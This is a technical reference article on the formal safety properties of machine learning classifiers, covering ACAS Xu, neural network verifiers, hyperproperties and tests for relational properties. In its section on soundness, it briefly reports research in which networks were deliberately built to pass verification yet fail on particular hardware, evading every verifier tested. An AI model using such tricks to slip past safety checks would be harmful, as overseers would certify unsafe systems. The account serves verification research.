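# Relational and Non-Relational Safety Properties of Machine Learning Classifiers

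## Classifiers, safety properties and what a guarantee means

A classifier is a function that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort photographs by what they show, loan applications into accept and refuse, or encounters between two aircraft by the turn one of them should make. A machine learning classifier takes its rule from examples rather than a programmer's instructions, so nobody has written down what it does on other inputs. Where a wrong answer can hurt people, engineers therefore state safety properties, which are requirements the classifier must meet on every input of some kind, including inputs nobody has tried. Many of these requirements are non-relational, meaning they concern one answer at a time. Relational requirements compare the answers to two or more inputs. A method that guarantees a non-relational requirement with little computation can be useless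 for a relational one.

### Scores, predictions and the ReLU unit

A classifier is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. The inputs describe the case being classified, for example by pixel brightnesses or by distances and speeds. The outputs are scores, one for each class, which many papers call logits. The prediction, written F(x), is the class with the highest score. Ties are rare, and any fixed rule will break them.

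The scores also rank the losing classes, and that ranking sometimes matters. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system whose sensors are too imprecise to tell it exactly what situation it is in. The system computes scores for several plausible situations, weights them by each situation's probability, adds them up and picks the class with the best total. A class that came second in every situation can win. A requirement on such a classifier may therefore well concern which class comes second or last, as well as which comes first.

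Researchers in this area mostly study neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z), so positive sums stay unchanged and negative sums become 0. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the examples.

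A toy classifier shows the arithmetic. It has one input, the distance x to an obstacle in kilometres, and two classes, "go on" and "turn". Two ReLU units produce the scores directly:

- score for "go on" = max(0, x − 1)
- score for "turn" = max(0, 3 − x)

At x = 1.5 the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so the prediction is "turn". At x = 4 they are 3 and 0 (the second sum is −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0), so the prediction is "go on". The scores cross at 2 km. Without the ReLUs, each score would be a straight line in x, no matter how many layers the network had. The bends that ReLUs introduce let a network fit complicated shapes but also make it hard to reason about.

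### Preconditions and postconditions

Most of the safety properties discussed here have the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy Q", where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For the toy classifier, a sensible property is that if x is at most 1.5, "turn" must score higher than "go on". If an input does not satisfy P, any output is allowed. A violation is an input that satisfies P but whose output does not satisfy Q, and one violation is enough to show that the property does not hold.

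The toy classifier has this property, and the proof takes two cases. Below 1 km, the score for "go on" is 0 and the score for "turn" is at least 2. Between 1 and 1.5 km, "go on" scores at most 0.5 and "turn" at least 1.5. These two cases cover infinitely many distances because, within each, every ReLU stays on one side of its bend, so each score is a linear function of distance. This method scales poorly because a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N cases.

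### ACAS Xu

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. It tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

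The developers computed the advisories in advance by an optimisation method and stored the result as a table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its size. Seven variables index the table:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's relative heading
- the speed of the own aircraft
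- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

A grid over these seven variables has 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table takes more than 2 GB, even after the developers thinned it by a factor of 180. Certified avionics hardware cannot hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

So they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. One large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is too slow for a system that must deliver an advisory every second, sometimes with thirty intruders nearby. They then trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of the time variable's nine grid values and the five possible previous advisories, so that only one network has to run at any moment. Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs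 and returns five scores. The set that verification researchers use has 300 ReLUs per network and occupies less than 3 MB in total. In the original networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Leino and colleagues reverse the order so that the highest score does, which matches the definition of F(x) above.

The ACAS Xu networks are research objects. The fielded system still uses certified lookup tables, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the table orders a turn. Five networks are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and agreement is lower in the states where a mistake would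 do the most harm.

Under a typical safety rule for these networks, if the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Any of the four turns satisfies this rule, including a turn in the worse direction, so the network has to learn from its training data which turn is right. Experts often write rules this way because they can name an answer that would be disastrous across a whole region of inputs even when they can't name the best answer at each point. A network can therefore satisfy the rule and still often be wrong. Under another ACAS Xu rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is far away and slow. A network that ranks it last breaks this rule even if it ranks the correct advisory first.

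### Testing, verification and construction

Engineers have three routes to confidence that a classifier has a property, and the evidence they end up with differs in kind.

Testing means running the classifier on many inputs and checking the outputs. Julian and colleagues ran their final set of networks through 10 million simulated encounters and found a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, slightly better than the 1.472 in 10,000 for the lookup table. This is useful evidence about average performance, but they note that it is not a proof about every state, because the inputs are continuous and a bad region can lie between the simulated points. A test is a proof only if it covers every case, which is impossible for a network over a continuous range but possible for a lookup table. Each of the five tables that Boniol and colleagues worked with has just under 90 million entries,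 so they could check their compressed version against every entry.

Verification starts from a trained network and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. Verifiers usually search for an input that satisfies P while its output breaks Q. If the search shows that no such input can exist, the property holds everywhere. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the verifier that made ACAS Xu a standard test. It treats the network as a system of linear equations plus ReLU conditions, lets variables break those conditions temporarily, and repairs them one by one. It splits into cases for a particular ReLU only when the repairs keep failing, so it usually avoids most of the 2^300 combinations. It proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total. On another rule, it ran out of time for four of the 45 networks. Some such failures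 are to be expected, because Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly.

A proof of this kind applies to only one set of weights. If it fails, the engineers can retrain the network and try again, with no assurance that they will ever succeed. A guarantee by construction avoids this problem because the designer builds the classifier so that the property holds for any weights, before and after training. Leino and colleagues do this by adding a final layer that checks the rules and reorders the scores if they break one. In the toy classifier, this layer would need a single instruction: if x is at most 1.5 and "go on" has the higher score, swap the two scores. The classifier would then never predict "go on" within 1.5 km, whatever its weights, though its predictions might otherwise be very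 inaccurate.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches a decision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead define completeness as certifying every true claim, and note that usage varies. The two definitions agree for a sound verifier that always finishes, since any claim it fails to certify must be false. Under their definition, a search for counterexamples that reports "safe" when it finds none is complete, because it certifies every safe network. Its failing that matters for safety is that it is unsound, since it can miss a counterexample and certify an unsafe network.

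Many fast verifiers instead compute a range that is sure to contain each score, and certify the property if even the worst combination of values in those ranges satisfies it. For example, the toy classifier's winning score is at least 1 for every distance between 1 and 3 km. But each score ranges from 0 to 2 over that interval, and a method that looks at the ranges separately has to allow for both scores being 0 at once, which never happens. It can therefore only return "don't know". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes this outcome as the mark of an incomplete verifier. Splitting the interval at 2 km proves the property, because "turn" scores at least 1 from 1 to 2 km and "go on" scores at least 1 from 2 to 3 km. Several leading tools compute quick bounds first, then split where the bounds are too loose.

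The verification community treats a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the annual competition for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

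Even a sound verifier proves something narrower than "this aircraft is safe". One reason is that the proof treats the network as a mathematical function over exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounding. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Szász and colleagues exploited such effects to build networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but fail on particular hardware or with a particular order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. These were deliberate attacks, so they are better evidence of what a malicious supplier could do than of what happens by accident. Katz and colleagues had already conceded that their own program, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed, does not strictly guarantee soundness, although its underlying method is provably sound and complete.

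The rule can also be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten customary ACAS Xu rules against the lookup tables, four failed on at least one table. This may be partly an artefact, since Katz and colleagues wrote several of the rules for one particular network and not for every previous advisory. Still, a network that obeyed all ten rules everywhere would, for some inputs, have to depart from the tables it was meant to copy. Satisfying a rule about single advisories also doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how they move over a whole sequence of advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats this as a separate problem about the network and the aircraft together.

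### One answer or two

The earlier proximity rule requires the toy classifier to predict "turn" within 1.5 km. A new consistency rule requires it to make the same prediction for any two distances that differ by no more than 100 metres. The classifier satisfies the proximity rule, as the two cases showed, but violates the consistency rule. At 1.95 km, the scores are 0.95 for "go on" and 1.05 for "turn", so it predicts "turn". At 2.05 km, the scores are reversed and it predicts "go on".

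Neither answer is wrong by itself. Turning at 1.95 km is reasonable and so is going on at 2.05 km, and an inspector who saw only one of the two would have nothing to object to. The fault lies in the pair. This makes the consistency rule relational and the proximity rule non-relational. (Boniol and colleagues use "relational" in another sense, for a rule that links two variables of one input, such as the speeds of the two aircraft. A rule of that sort still judges one answer at a time.)

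ACAS Xu also has both kinds of requirement. The head-on rule applies to single advisories, while the requirement that nearly identical encounters get nearly identical scores applies to pairs of encounters. Katz and colleagues tried to verify the pairwise requirement over all inputs by placing two copies of a network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search can no longer be limited to a small region of inputs. They succeeded only on small networks. Until recently, the competition's standard file format could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can.

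Better tools may reduce the practical obstacles of larger searches and missing notation. Extending the swap from the proximity rule to the consistency rule is difficult for a different reason. The swap enforced the proximity rule because the final layer had access to the one distance and two scores it needed. To enforce the consistency rule at 1.95 km, the same layer would have to account for the predictions at 2.05 km and at every other distance within 100 metres. This may only require more work, or it may be impossible for any layer of this kind.

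## The exact difference between the two kinds of property

Whether any final layer could enforce the consistency rule depends on exactly how that rule differs from the proximity rule. An exact definition of the difference has to depend on which classifiers comply with a rule, because rewording a rule can change how many answers it mentions without changing what it requires. For example, one could reword the proximity rule to require that "turn" win at both of any two distances of at most 1.5 km. The same classifiers would comply, and an inspector could still check the rule one answer at a time.

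### Arity

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, give a general form that covers most of the properties in this field:

for all inputs x₁, …, xₖ: if Q(x₁, …, xₖ), then R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

Here Q is a condition on the inputs and R is a condition on the outputs. (In the single-input rules above, these were called P and Q.) The arity k is the number of executions the property compares. An execution is one run of the classifier, consisting of an input and the output it produces.

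With k = 1, the form is an ordinary rule with a precondition and a postcondition, such as the head-on rule for ACAS Xu. In that rule, Leino and colleagues define "almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed" to mean that the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more. Every quantity in the rule belongs to a single encounter. The consistency rule needs k = 2. Its Q is "x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 100 metres" and its R is "F(x₁) = F(x₂)".

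A property is non-relational if it has an equivalent form with k = 1, meaning a form that exactly the same classifiers satisfy. It is relational if it compares two or more executions and has no such form. The two-distance version of the proximity rule is therefore non-relational, even though it is written with k = 2. Francobaldi and colleagues use a simpler convention that counts every property with k above 1 as relational. The two conventions mostly agree on practical rules, because people seldom write a rule with more inputs than it needs. Proofs about what a correction can achieve need the first, stricter convention.

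A rule can also mention inputs that the model never runs on. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) tests a model that judges whether hotel reviews are positive or negative. One rule takes two reviews and builds a third by adding the second guest's complaints to the first guest's review. The model must not judge this third review more favourably than the first. The rule mentions three reviews, but the model runs only on the first and third, so the arity is 2.

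The general form needs one extension, which is to let R refer to the inputs as well as the outputs. A common requirement limits how fast a score may change as the input changes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a bound K on the ratio |f(x₁)ᵢ − f(x₂)ᵢ| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖, where f(x)ᵢ is the score of class i. How much the scores may differ then depends on how far apart the inputs are. The definition in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) includes this extension, and the rest of this section does the same.

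With that extension, every property with k = 1 comes down to one line:

f(x) ∈ S(x) for every input x

S(x) is the set of score vectors that the property allows at x. For the proximity rule, if x is at most 1.5 km, S(x) contains only the vectors in which "turn" scores highest, and if x is larger, it contains all vectors. If a classifier must obey several such rules, S(x) contains the vectors that satisfy all of them.

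### Scope

Arity is independent of scope, which concerns the inputs a property covers. Francobaldi and colleagues call a property local if its conditions depend on particular data points and global if it also applies far from any data. All four combinations occur:

| | Non-relational | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Every image within a small distance of one particular photograph of a stop sign gets the label "stop sign". | No single pattern of small changes, added to each of five given photographs, makes the classifier mislabel all five. |
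| Global | The head-on rule for ACAS Xu. | Of any two loan applicants who differ only in income, the classifier never accepts the poorer and refuses the richer. |

The rule about five photographs concerns a pattern called a universal adversarial perturbation. The rule's arity is 5 because we can say the pattern has worked only after seeing the answers to all five altered photographs.

Arity and scope are easy to confuse because the most familiar comparison in the field changes both at once. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts local robustness (inputs near a given point get the same label as that point) with global robustness (any two nearby inputs get similar outputs). It identifies the number of free inputs as the essential difference, since only the altered input varies in the local property, while both inputs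 vary in the global one. Boetius and Leue explain the same contrast by the presence of a reference point. Near a known image, the right class is also known, so a single run can reveal a mistake, whereas the right class is not known for two arbitrary inputs. Both explanations are correct for robustness. The head-on rule, however, has only one free input even though it covers a whole region of encounters without reference to any data point, because the rule itself specifies the forbidden answer.

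### Non-interference and hyperproperties

The distinction comes from computer security. Under non-interference, a confidentiality policy, commands from users with a high clearance must not affect what users with a low clearance observe. Suppose a general submits a secret print job and a clerk then sees the message "3 jobs waiting". The message leaks information about the secret job if she would have seen "2 jobs waiting" without it, but not if she would have seen "3 jobs waiting" anyway. The record of this run is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a second run with the general's command removed.

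*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory around policies such as non-interference. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run, and a system is represented by the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set P of allowed traces, and a system has the property if T ⊆ P, so one can check each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed systems, and a system has it if T ∈ H. Every trace property P can be restated as a hyperproperty by letting H be the set of all subsets of P. Non-interference is a hyperproperty that cannot be restated as a trace property.

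If a system satisfies a trace property, removing traces cannot make it violate that property, because every remaining trace was already acceptable. Removing traces can, however, make a system violate some security policies. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. A version that always outputs the secret bit has only a subset of the original traces, yet it reveals the secret. Removing traces is not a reliable test for whether a property is relational, because some relational properties also survive every removal. One is observational determinism, which requires any two traces that look alike to a low-clearance user at the start to keep looking alike. Removing traces cannot create a pair that violates this policy, but the policy is still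 relational because it compares two traces.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every system that violates it has a set of at most k finite trace prefixes such that any other system containing those prefixes also violates it. Observational determinism is 2-safety because two runs that start alike and then visibly differ are enough to prove a violation. The 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the ordinary safety properties of single traces.

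### Executions and counterexamples of a classifier

Classifiers are simpler than the systems this theory was made for. Athavale and colleagues define a network's trace as the list of values in all its layers, from input to output. Because the network is deterministic, the input fixes the whole trace, so a statement about all traces is a statement about all inputs. For requirements on the answers alone, the pair (x, f(x)) can serve as the trace, and we can treat the classifier as the set T of all such pairs. Let P be the set of allowed pairs, those (x, y) with y in S(x). Then T ⊆ P means that f(x) lies in S(x) for every x. In this sense, a classifier's trace properties are exactly its non-relational properties.

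The definition of k-safety also becomes shorter. A property is k-safety if every classifier that violates it has a set of at most k executions that no compliant classifier could contain. Every property in the general form with arity k is k-safety, because if k inputs satisfy Q and their outputs break R, any other classifier that gives the same outputs for those inputs also violates the property. Conversely, every k-safety property fits the general form when R is defined to fail for exactly those groups of k executions that no compliant classifier could contain.

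The two kinds of property differ in what a counterexample looks like. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a bank's credit model. One rule is that the model should refuse a loan to anyone with no income. A single applicant with no income who gets a loan refutes this rule. Another rule is that if the model refuses a person, it should still refuse them if their income falls. Refuting this rule takes two applications, one that the model refuses and one from the same person with a lower income that it accepts.

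A test case for a k-safety property consists of k inputs. Christakis and colleagues generated such cases for models trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether offenders will commit another crime. One of their properties is that more felonies must not lower the predicted risk. A model violates this property if, for two people who differ only in their number of felonies, it gives the one with more felonies the lower risk. Christakis and colleagues found violations of seven of their 12 properties in a neural network trained on this dataset.

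Arity can be much higher than 2. The same researchers tested a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Lower ground gives the spacecraft more time, so landing should be no harder. Because the simulation involves chance, they ran ten games from each of two starting positions, one with the original ground and one with lower ground. The property requires at least as many successful landings over the lower ground. A counterexample consists of all 20 games, so they call the property 20-safety. This counts each game as one execution, although the program chooses many actions during a game.

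### The recombination test

A counterexample with k inputs does not prove that a property is relational, because a property can be worded to use two inputs when one would be enough. The two-distance version of the proximity rule is an example. The following test determines whether a property is relational, however it is worded. The test and its proof, as stated here for classifiers, were worked out for this reference.

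Take all the classifiers that comply with a property. Build a new function h by going through the inputs one at a time and copying, at each input x, the answer that some compliant classifier gives at x. The choice of classifier may change from one input to the next. Call any h built this way a recombination. Then:

**A property is non-relational exactly when every recombination of compliant classifiers also complies.**

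For one direction, suppose the property is non-relational, so it has the form "f(x) ∈ S(x) for every x". Let h be a recombination. At every input x, h(x) is the output of some compliant classifier at x, so it lies in S(x). Therefore h complies.

For the other direction, suppose every recombination complies. Let S(x) be the set of all answers that compliant classifiers give at x. Every compliant f then has f(x) in S(x) for every x. Conversely, take any function f with f(x) in S(x) for every x. At each x, some compliant classifier gives the answer f(x), so f is a recombination and by assumption complies. The compliant classifiers are therefore exactly the functions with f(x) in S(x) for every x, which is the non-relational form.

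A classifier that always predicts "turn" complies with the consistency rule, and so does one that always predicts "go on". A classifier that copies the first up to 2 km and the second beyond makes the same predictions as the toy classifier, which breaks the rule. The consistency rule is therefore relational, and no rewording can turn it into a rule about single answers. Every classifier that complies with the proximity rule predicts "turn" at every distance up to 1.5 km, so any recombination of them does too. The proximity rule is therefore non-relational, and so is its two-distance version, which has the same compliant classifiers.

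A recombination may jump from one answer to another. A ReLU network may be unable to reproduce it exactly, because the network's scores change continuously. This does not affect the test, because a property is a requirement on functions and is defined even for those that no particular network can compute.

Mathematicians have studied the same idea for functions that can be integrated. Cellina, Colombo and Fonda (1986) call a set of such functions decomposable if, for any two functions in the set, using one on part of the domain and the other on the rest gives another function in the set. They credit the term to Hiai and Umegaki (1977), whose *Integrals, conditional expectations, and martingales of multivalued functions* proves a counterpart of the second direction above. It shows that a decomposable set consists of all the functions whose value at each x lies in some S(x), provided the set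 is also closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its sequences. Some such condition is necessary if one combines only two functions at a time. For example, suppose a classifier may predict "turn" at only finitely many distances. Any combination of two compliant classifiers still complies. But for each distance, some compliant classifier predicts "turn" there, and copying all those answers gives a classifier that predicts "turn" everywhere, which breaks the rule. The test above avoids this problem because it allows a different classifier at every input.

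### The constant-classifier test

Applying the recombination test requires some knowledge of the compliant classifiers, but a shortcut is often enough. **If every constant classifier (one that returns the same scores for every input) complies with a property and some other classifier does not, the property is relational.**

The proof is by contradiction. If the property were non-relational, each input x would have a set S(x) of allowed outputs. For every score vector v, the constant classifier that always returns v satisfies the property, so v would belong to every S(x). Each S(x) would then contain every possible output, and every classifier would satisfy the property. This contradicts the assumption that some classifier violates it. If the property concerns only predicted classes, it is enough to check one constant classifier per class.

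The income rule in the table above is relational by this test. A model that accepts everybody satisfies it, as does a model that refuses everybody, but a model that accepts only the poor does not. Robustness, monotonicity and fairness rules are often relational too, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer cannot treat two inputs differently.

The consistency rule is an extreme case because only constant classifiers satisfy it. Any two distances can be connected in steps of 100 metres, and the prediction may not change at any step. Boetius and Leue make the same point about global robustness, showing that if all inputs in every small ball must get the same class, the whole input space gets one class. Researchers therefore use weaker versions. Boetius and Leue describe one that allows small changes in the scores and another that adds an extra class for inputs too close to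 a boundary. Athavale and colleagues require agreement only if the classifier is highly confident about at least one of the two inputs. All three versions remain relational, since every constant classifier satisfies them and a classifier that jumps with high confidence between two ordinary classes does not.

The constant-classifier test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose a rule requires that when an ACAS Xu encounter is reflected left to right, the advisory is reflected too. A classifier that always predicts "strong left" breaks this rule, because the reflected encounter should get "strong right", so the test gives no result. The rule is still relational, because two classifiers that satisfy it can be combined into one that doesn't. The first always predicts "clear of conflict". The second turns strongly away from an intruder on either side and predicts "clear of conflict"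 if the intruder is dead ahead. A third classifier that copies the second for intruders on the right and the first for all others breaks the rule, because it predicts "strong left" for an intruder on the right but "clear of conflict" for the mirror image.

The tests also show that local robustness is ambiguous. Francobaldi and colleagues write it as f(x) = f(x₀) for every x near a data point x₀ and give it arity 1. Athavale and colleagues and Fukuda and colleagues also treat it as a property of single runs. Taken literally, however, the formula compares two outputs of the same classifier. Every constant classifier satisfies it, so the property is relational. If the rule instead specifies the correct label, as the stop-sign rule does, a constant classifier with the wrong label violates it, and the allowed sets S(x) exist. For a finished network the difference is harmless, because one can run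 it once on x₀ and treat the resulting label as given. A design that must guarantee the property for any weights has no such label, so the two versions must be distinguished there.

### Requirements beyond k-safety

A property that fails the recombination test is not necessarily k-safety, because there may be no fixed number of executions that is enough to prove every violation. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its executions. This policy is k-safety for a given k. If it must hold for every k at once, no fixed number of executions is always enough, although finitely many still prove each violation. Similarly, a classifier can be required to limit the total rise and fall of a score as the distance grows from 0 to 4 km. A finite list of distances can prove any violation, but the list may have to be very long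 if the score wavers in many tiny steps.

No finite set of counterexamples can refute some statistical requirements. Suppose a classifier may err on at most 1 per cent of encounters drawn from a continuous distribution. Any finite list of encounters has probability zero, so no finite list of mistakes proves a violation. The requirement is not non-relational either. For each encounter, there is a compliant classifier that errs there and almost nowhere else, and combining those errors gives a classifier that is wrong everywhere. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar observation about a limit on mean response time over all runs of a system, since enough fast responses can always outweigh the slow ones already observed. With a finite test set, however, a list of mistakes can prove a violation. "At most 100 errors on these 10,000 labelled images" is 101-safety, because 101 errors refute it.

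Other requirements are that something must exist. A bank might want every refused applicant to have some realistic change to the application that would lead to acceptance. If infinitely many changes are possible, no finite list of refusals can show that none would work. This requirement has the pattern "for every input there exists another", while the general form has only "for all". Clarkson and Schneider discuss a security policy with this pattern, generalised non-interference. For any two traces, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Deleting the third trace violates the policy. Deleting traces never violates a k-safety property, so the policy cannot be k-safety for any k.

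### Names in the literature

Papers on classifiers use several names for the same division. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses "safety" and "hypersafety" for properties of a network that indicates whether a pilot should land or go around. Seshia adds the word "Boolean" to distinguish requirements that a system either meets or breaks from quantitative ones, such as a controller's reward.

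| Work | One execution | Two or more executions |
|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | non-relational safety property | |
| Francobaldi and colleagues | trace property | relational property |
| Fukuda and colleagues | trace property | relational specification |
| Athavale and colleagues | traditional safety property | 2-safety property, hyperproperty |
| Christakis and colleagues | standard safety or 1-safety property | k-safety property |
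| Boetius and Leue | property | hyperproperty |
| Urban | safety | hypersafety |
| Seshia | Boolean trace property | Boolean hyperproperty |

"Hyperproperty" is the term most likely to mislead. In security theory it covers every requirement on a system, including those that concern one trace at a time, but papers on neural networks usually reserve it for requirements that compare executions. A proof that a method handles "hyperproperties" may therefore cover more or less than a reader expects. The number of executions in the proof's definitions shows its scope more reliably.

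## Which practical requirements fall on which side

Engineers rarely state a requirement in the exact form that the recombination test needs. They have to write it as a formula, then check whether every classifier assembled input by input from compliant classifiers also complies. The choice of formula often decides the result, because a phrase such as "robust" or "don't change the advice" can describe either a relational or a non-relational property.

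### The ten ACAS Xu rules

Katz and colleagues wrote each of their ten ACAS Xu rules for some or all of the 45 networks. The table treats all 45 as a single classifier with seven inputs, which uses the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to choose a network. A rule written for one network therefore has two extra conditions in its precondition. The table omits some of the limits on speed and heading and includes the Reluplex verifier's results. "First" and "last" refer to the ranking of the five advisories from best to worst.

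| Rule | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder about 56,000 feet away or more, and much slower | The score of "clear of conflict" is no worse than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | As in rule 1, after any advisory to turn | "Clear of conflict" does not come last | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not come first | Proved for 42 networks |
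| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | "Clear of conflict" does not come first | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, ahead to the left, approaching | "Strong right" comes first | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the nose | "Clear of conflict" comes first | Proved for 1 network |
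| 7 | Intruder anywhere, with 100 seconds of vertical separation left | Neither strong turn comes first | No answer for 1 network |
| 8 | Intruder behind, with 100 seconds of vertical separation left, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" comes first | Violated by 1 network |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, ahead to the right, approaching, after "weak right" | "Strong left" comes first | Proved for 1 network |
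| 10 | Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 feet away on the left, at least 0.7 radians off the nose, after "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" comes first | Proved for 1 network |

All ten rules are non-relational because each one fixes a set S(x) of allowed score vectors for every input x. For rule 5, S(x) contains only the vectors in which "strong right" scores best if x fits the situation the rule describes, and all vectors otherwise.

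Rule 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" to at most 1,500 on the networks' original scale, where lower is better. Leino and colleagues observe that the other nine rules concern only the order of the scores. They leave rule 1 out of their correction method because exact scores often mean little. For example, doubling every score keeps every ranking but moves a score of 1,000 past the threshold. A layer that only reorders scores may therefore be unable to enforce rule 1. Rule 1 still has arity 1, because a single score vector is enough to show a violation.

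The 35 violations of rule 2 show that a precise rule can also be stricter than necessary. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" low even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable.

### Forbidden outputs and class hierarchies

The same reasoning applies to every rule of the form "if x lies in region A, f(x) must lie in region B", including rules that forbid certain outputs in a given region of inputs. If region A is the whole input space, S(x) is the same for every x.

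Leino and colleagues propose a rule of this sort for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes form 20 superclasses of five, such as trees or fish. If the top class belongs to a superclass C, the five highest scores must all belong to C:

if F(x) ∈ C, then f(x)ⱼ < f(x)ᵢ for every class i in C and every class j outside C

The rule is non-relational because its condition, F(x) ∈ C, refers to the output of the same run that the rule constrains. One network with ordinary training violated the rule on about 98 per cent of inputs. The training labels specify only the correct class, not how the other classes should rank, which makes the high violation rate less alarming.

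The purpose behind this rule is relational, however. Leino and colleagues have in mind a program that averages the scores from several samples and picks the class with the best average among those that reached the top five. That class should share its superclass with the top class of at least one sample. Suppose that "maple" scores 10 on one photograph and 0 on another, "shark" scores 0 and 10, and "bus" scores 8 on both, with all three in the top five each time. "Bus" wins with an average of 8, against 5 for each of the others, although no vehicle class ranked first on either photograph. A constant classifier cannot produce this result, because averaging identical scores leaves the winner unchanged, so the averaging requirement is relational by the constant-classifier test.

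The superclass rule still guarantees the relational requirement. If the top five classes of each photograph belong to one superclass, any class the program can pick shares a superclass with some photograph's top class. A strict non-relational rule can thus stand in for a relational requirement, but this one also excludes harmless classifiers, such as one that always returns the same ranking with a tree first and a fish second.

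### Global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness

Francobaldi and colleagues express three common relational properties with one template. For a function f that returns a single number, it reads:

if a ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≤ d

The limits a and b can differ from feature to feature. The properties differ only in the limits:

| Property | Permitted difference between the inputs | Permitted value of f(x₁) − f(x₂) |
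|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | At most δ in every feature, in either direction | From −ε to ε |
| Individual fairness | Any difference in the protected features, none in the others | From −ε to ε |
| Monotonicity | x₁ is no higher than x₂ in the chosen features and equal in the others | At most 0 |

Each property in the table allows an output difference of zero, so every constant function satisfies it. Each also rules out some non-constant functions, so all three properties are relational. For a classifier, one can apply the template to each score or to the gap between two scores.

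**Global robustness** requires any two inputs within δ of each other to get scores within ε of each other. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of a cruise control whose actions should not change drastically between similar driving situations. The toy classifier from the first section satisfies this property with δ and ε both equal to 0.1, because neither score changes by more than 0.1 over 100 metres. Since the property limits only how much the scores change, it allows the classifier to switch from "turn" to "go on" at 2 km, which the stricter consistency rule forbids.

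**Monotonicity** requires that raising one feature, while the others stay equal, never move the output in the wrong direction. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity omits the condition on the other features and compares any two inputs where one is at least as high as the other in the chosen feature. Taken literally, this is far stronger than intended. If the chosen feature is income, two loan applicants with equal incomes must get equal scores whatever their debts, because the formula allows neither to score lower than the other. The score can then depend only on income.

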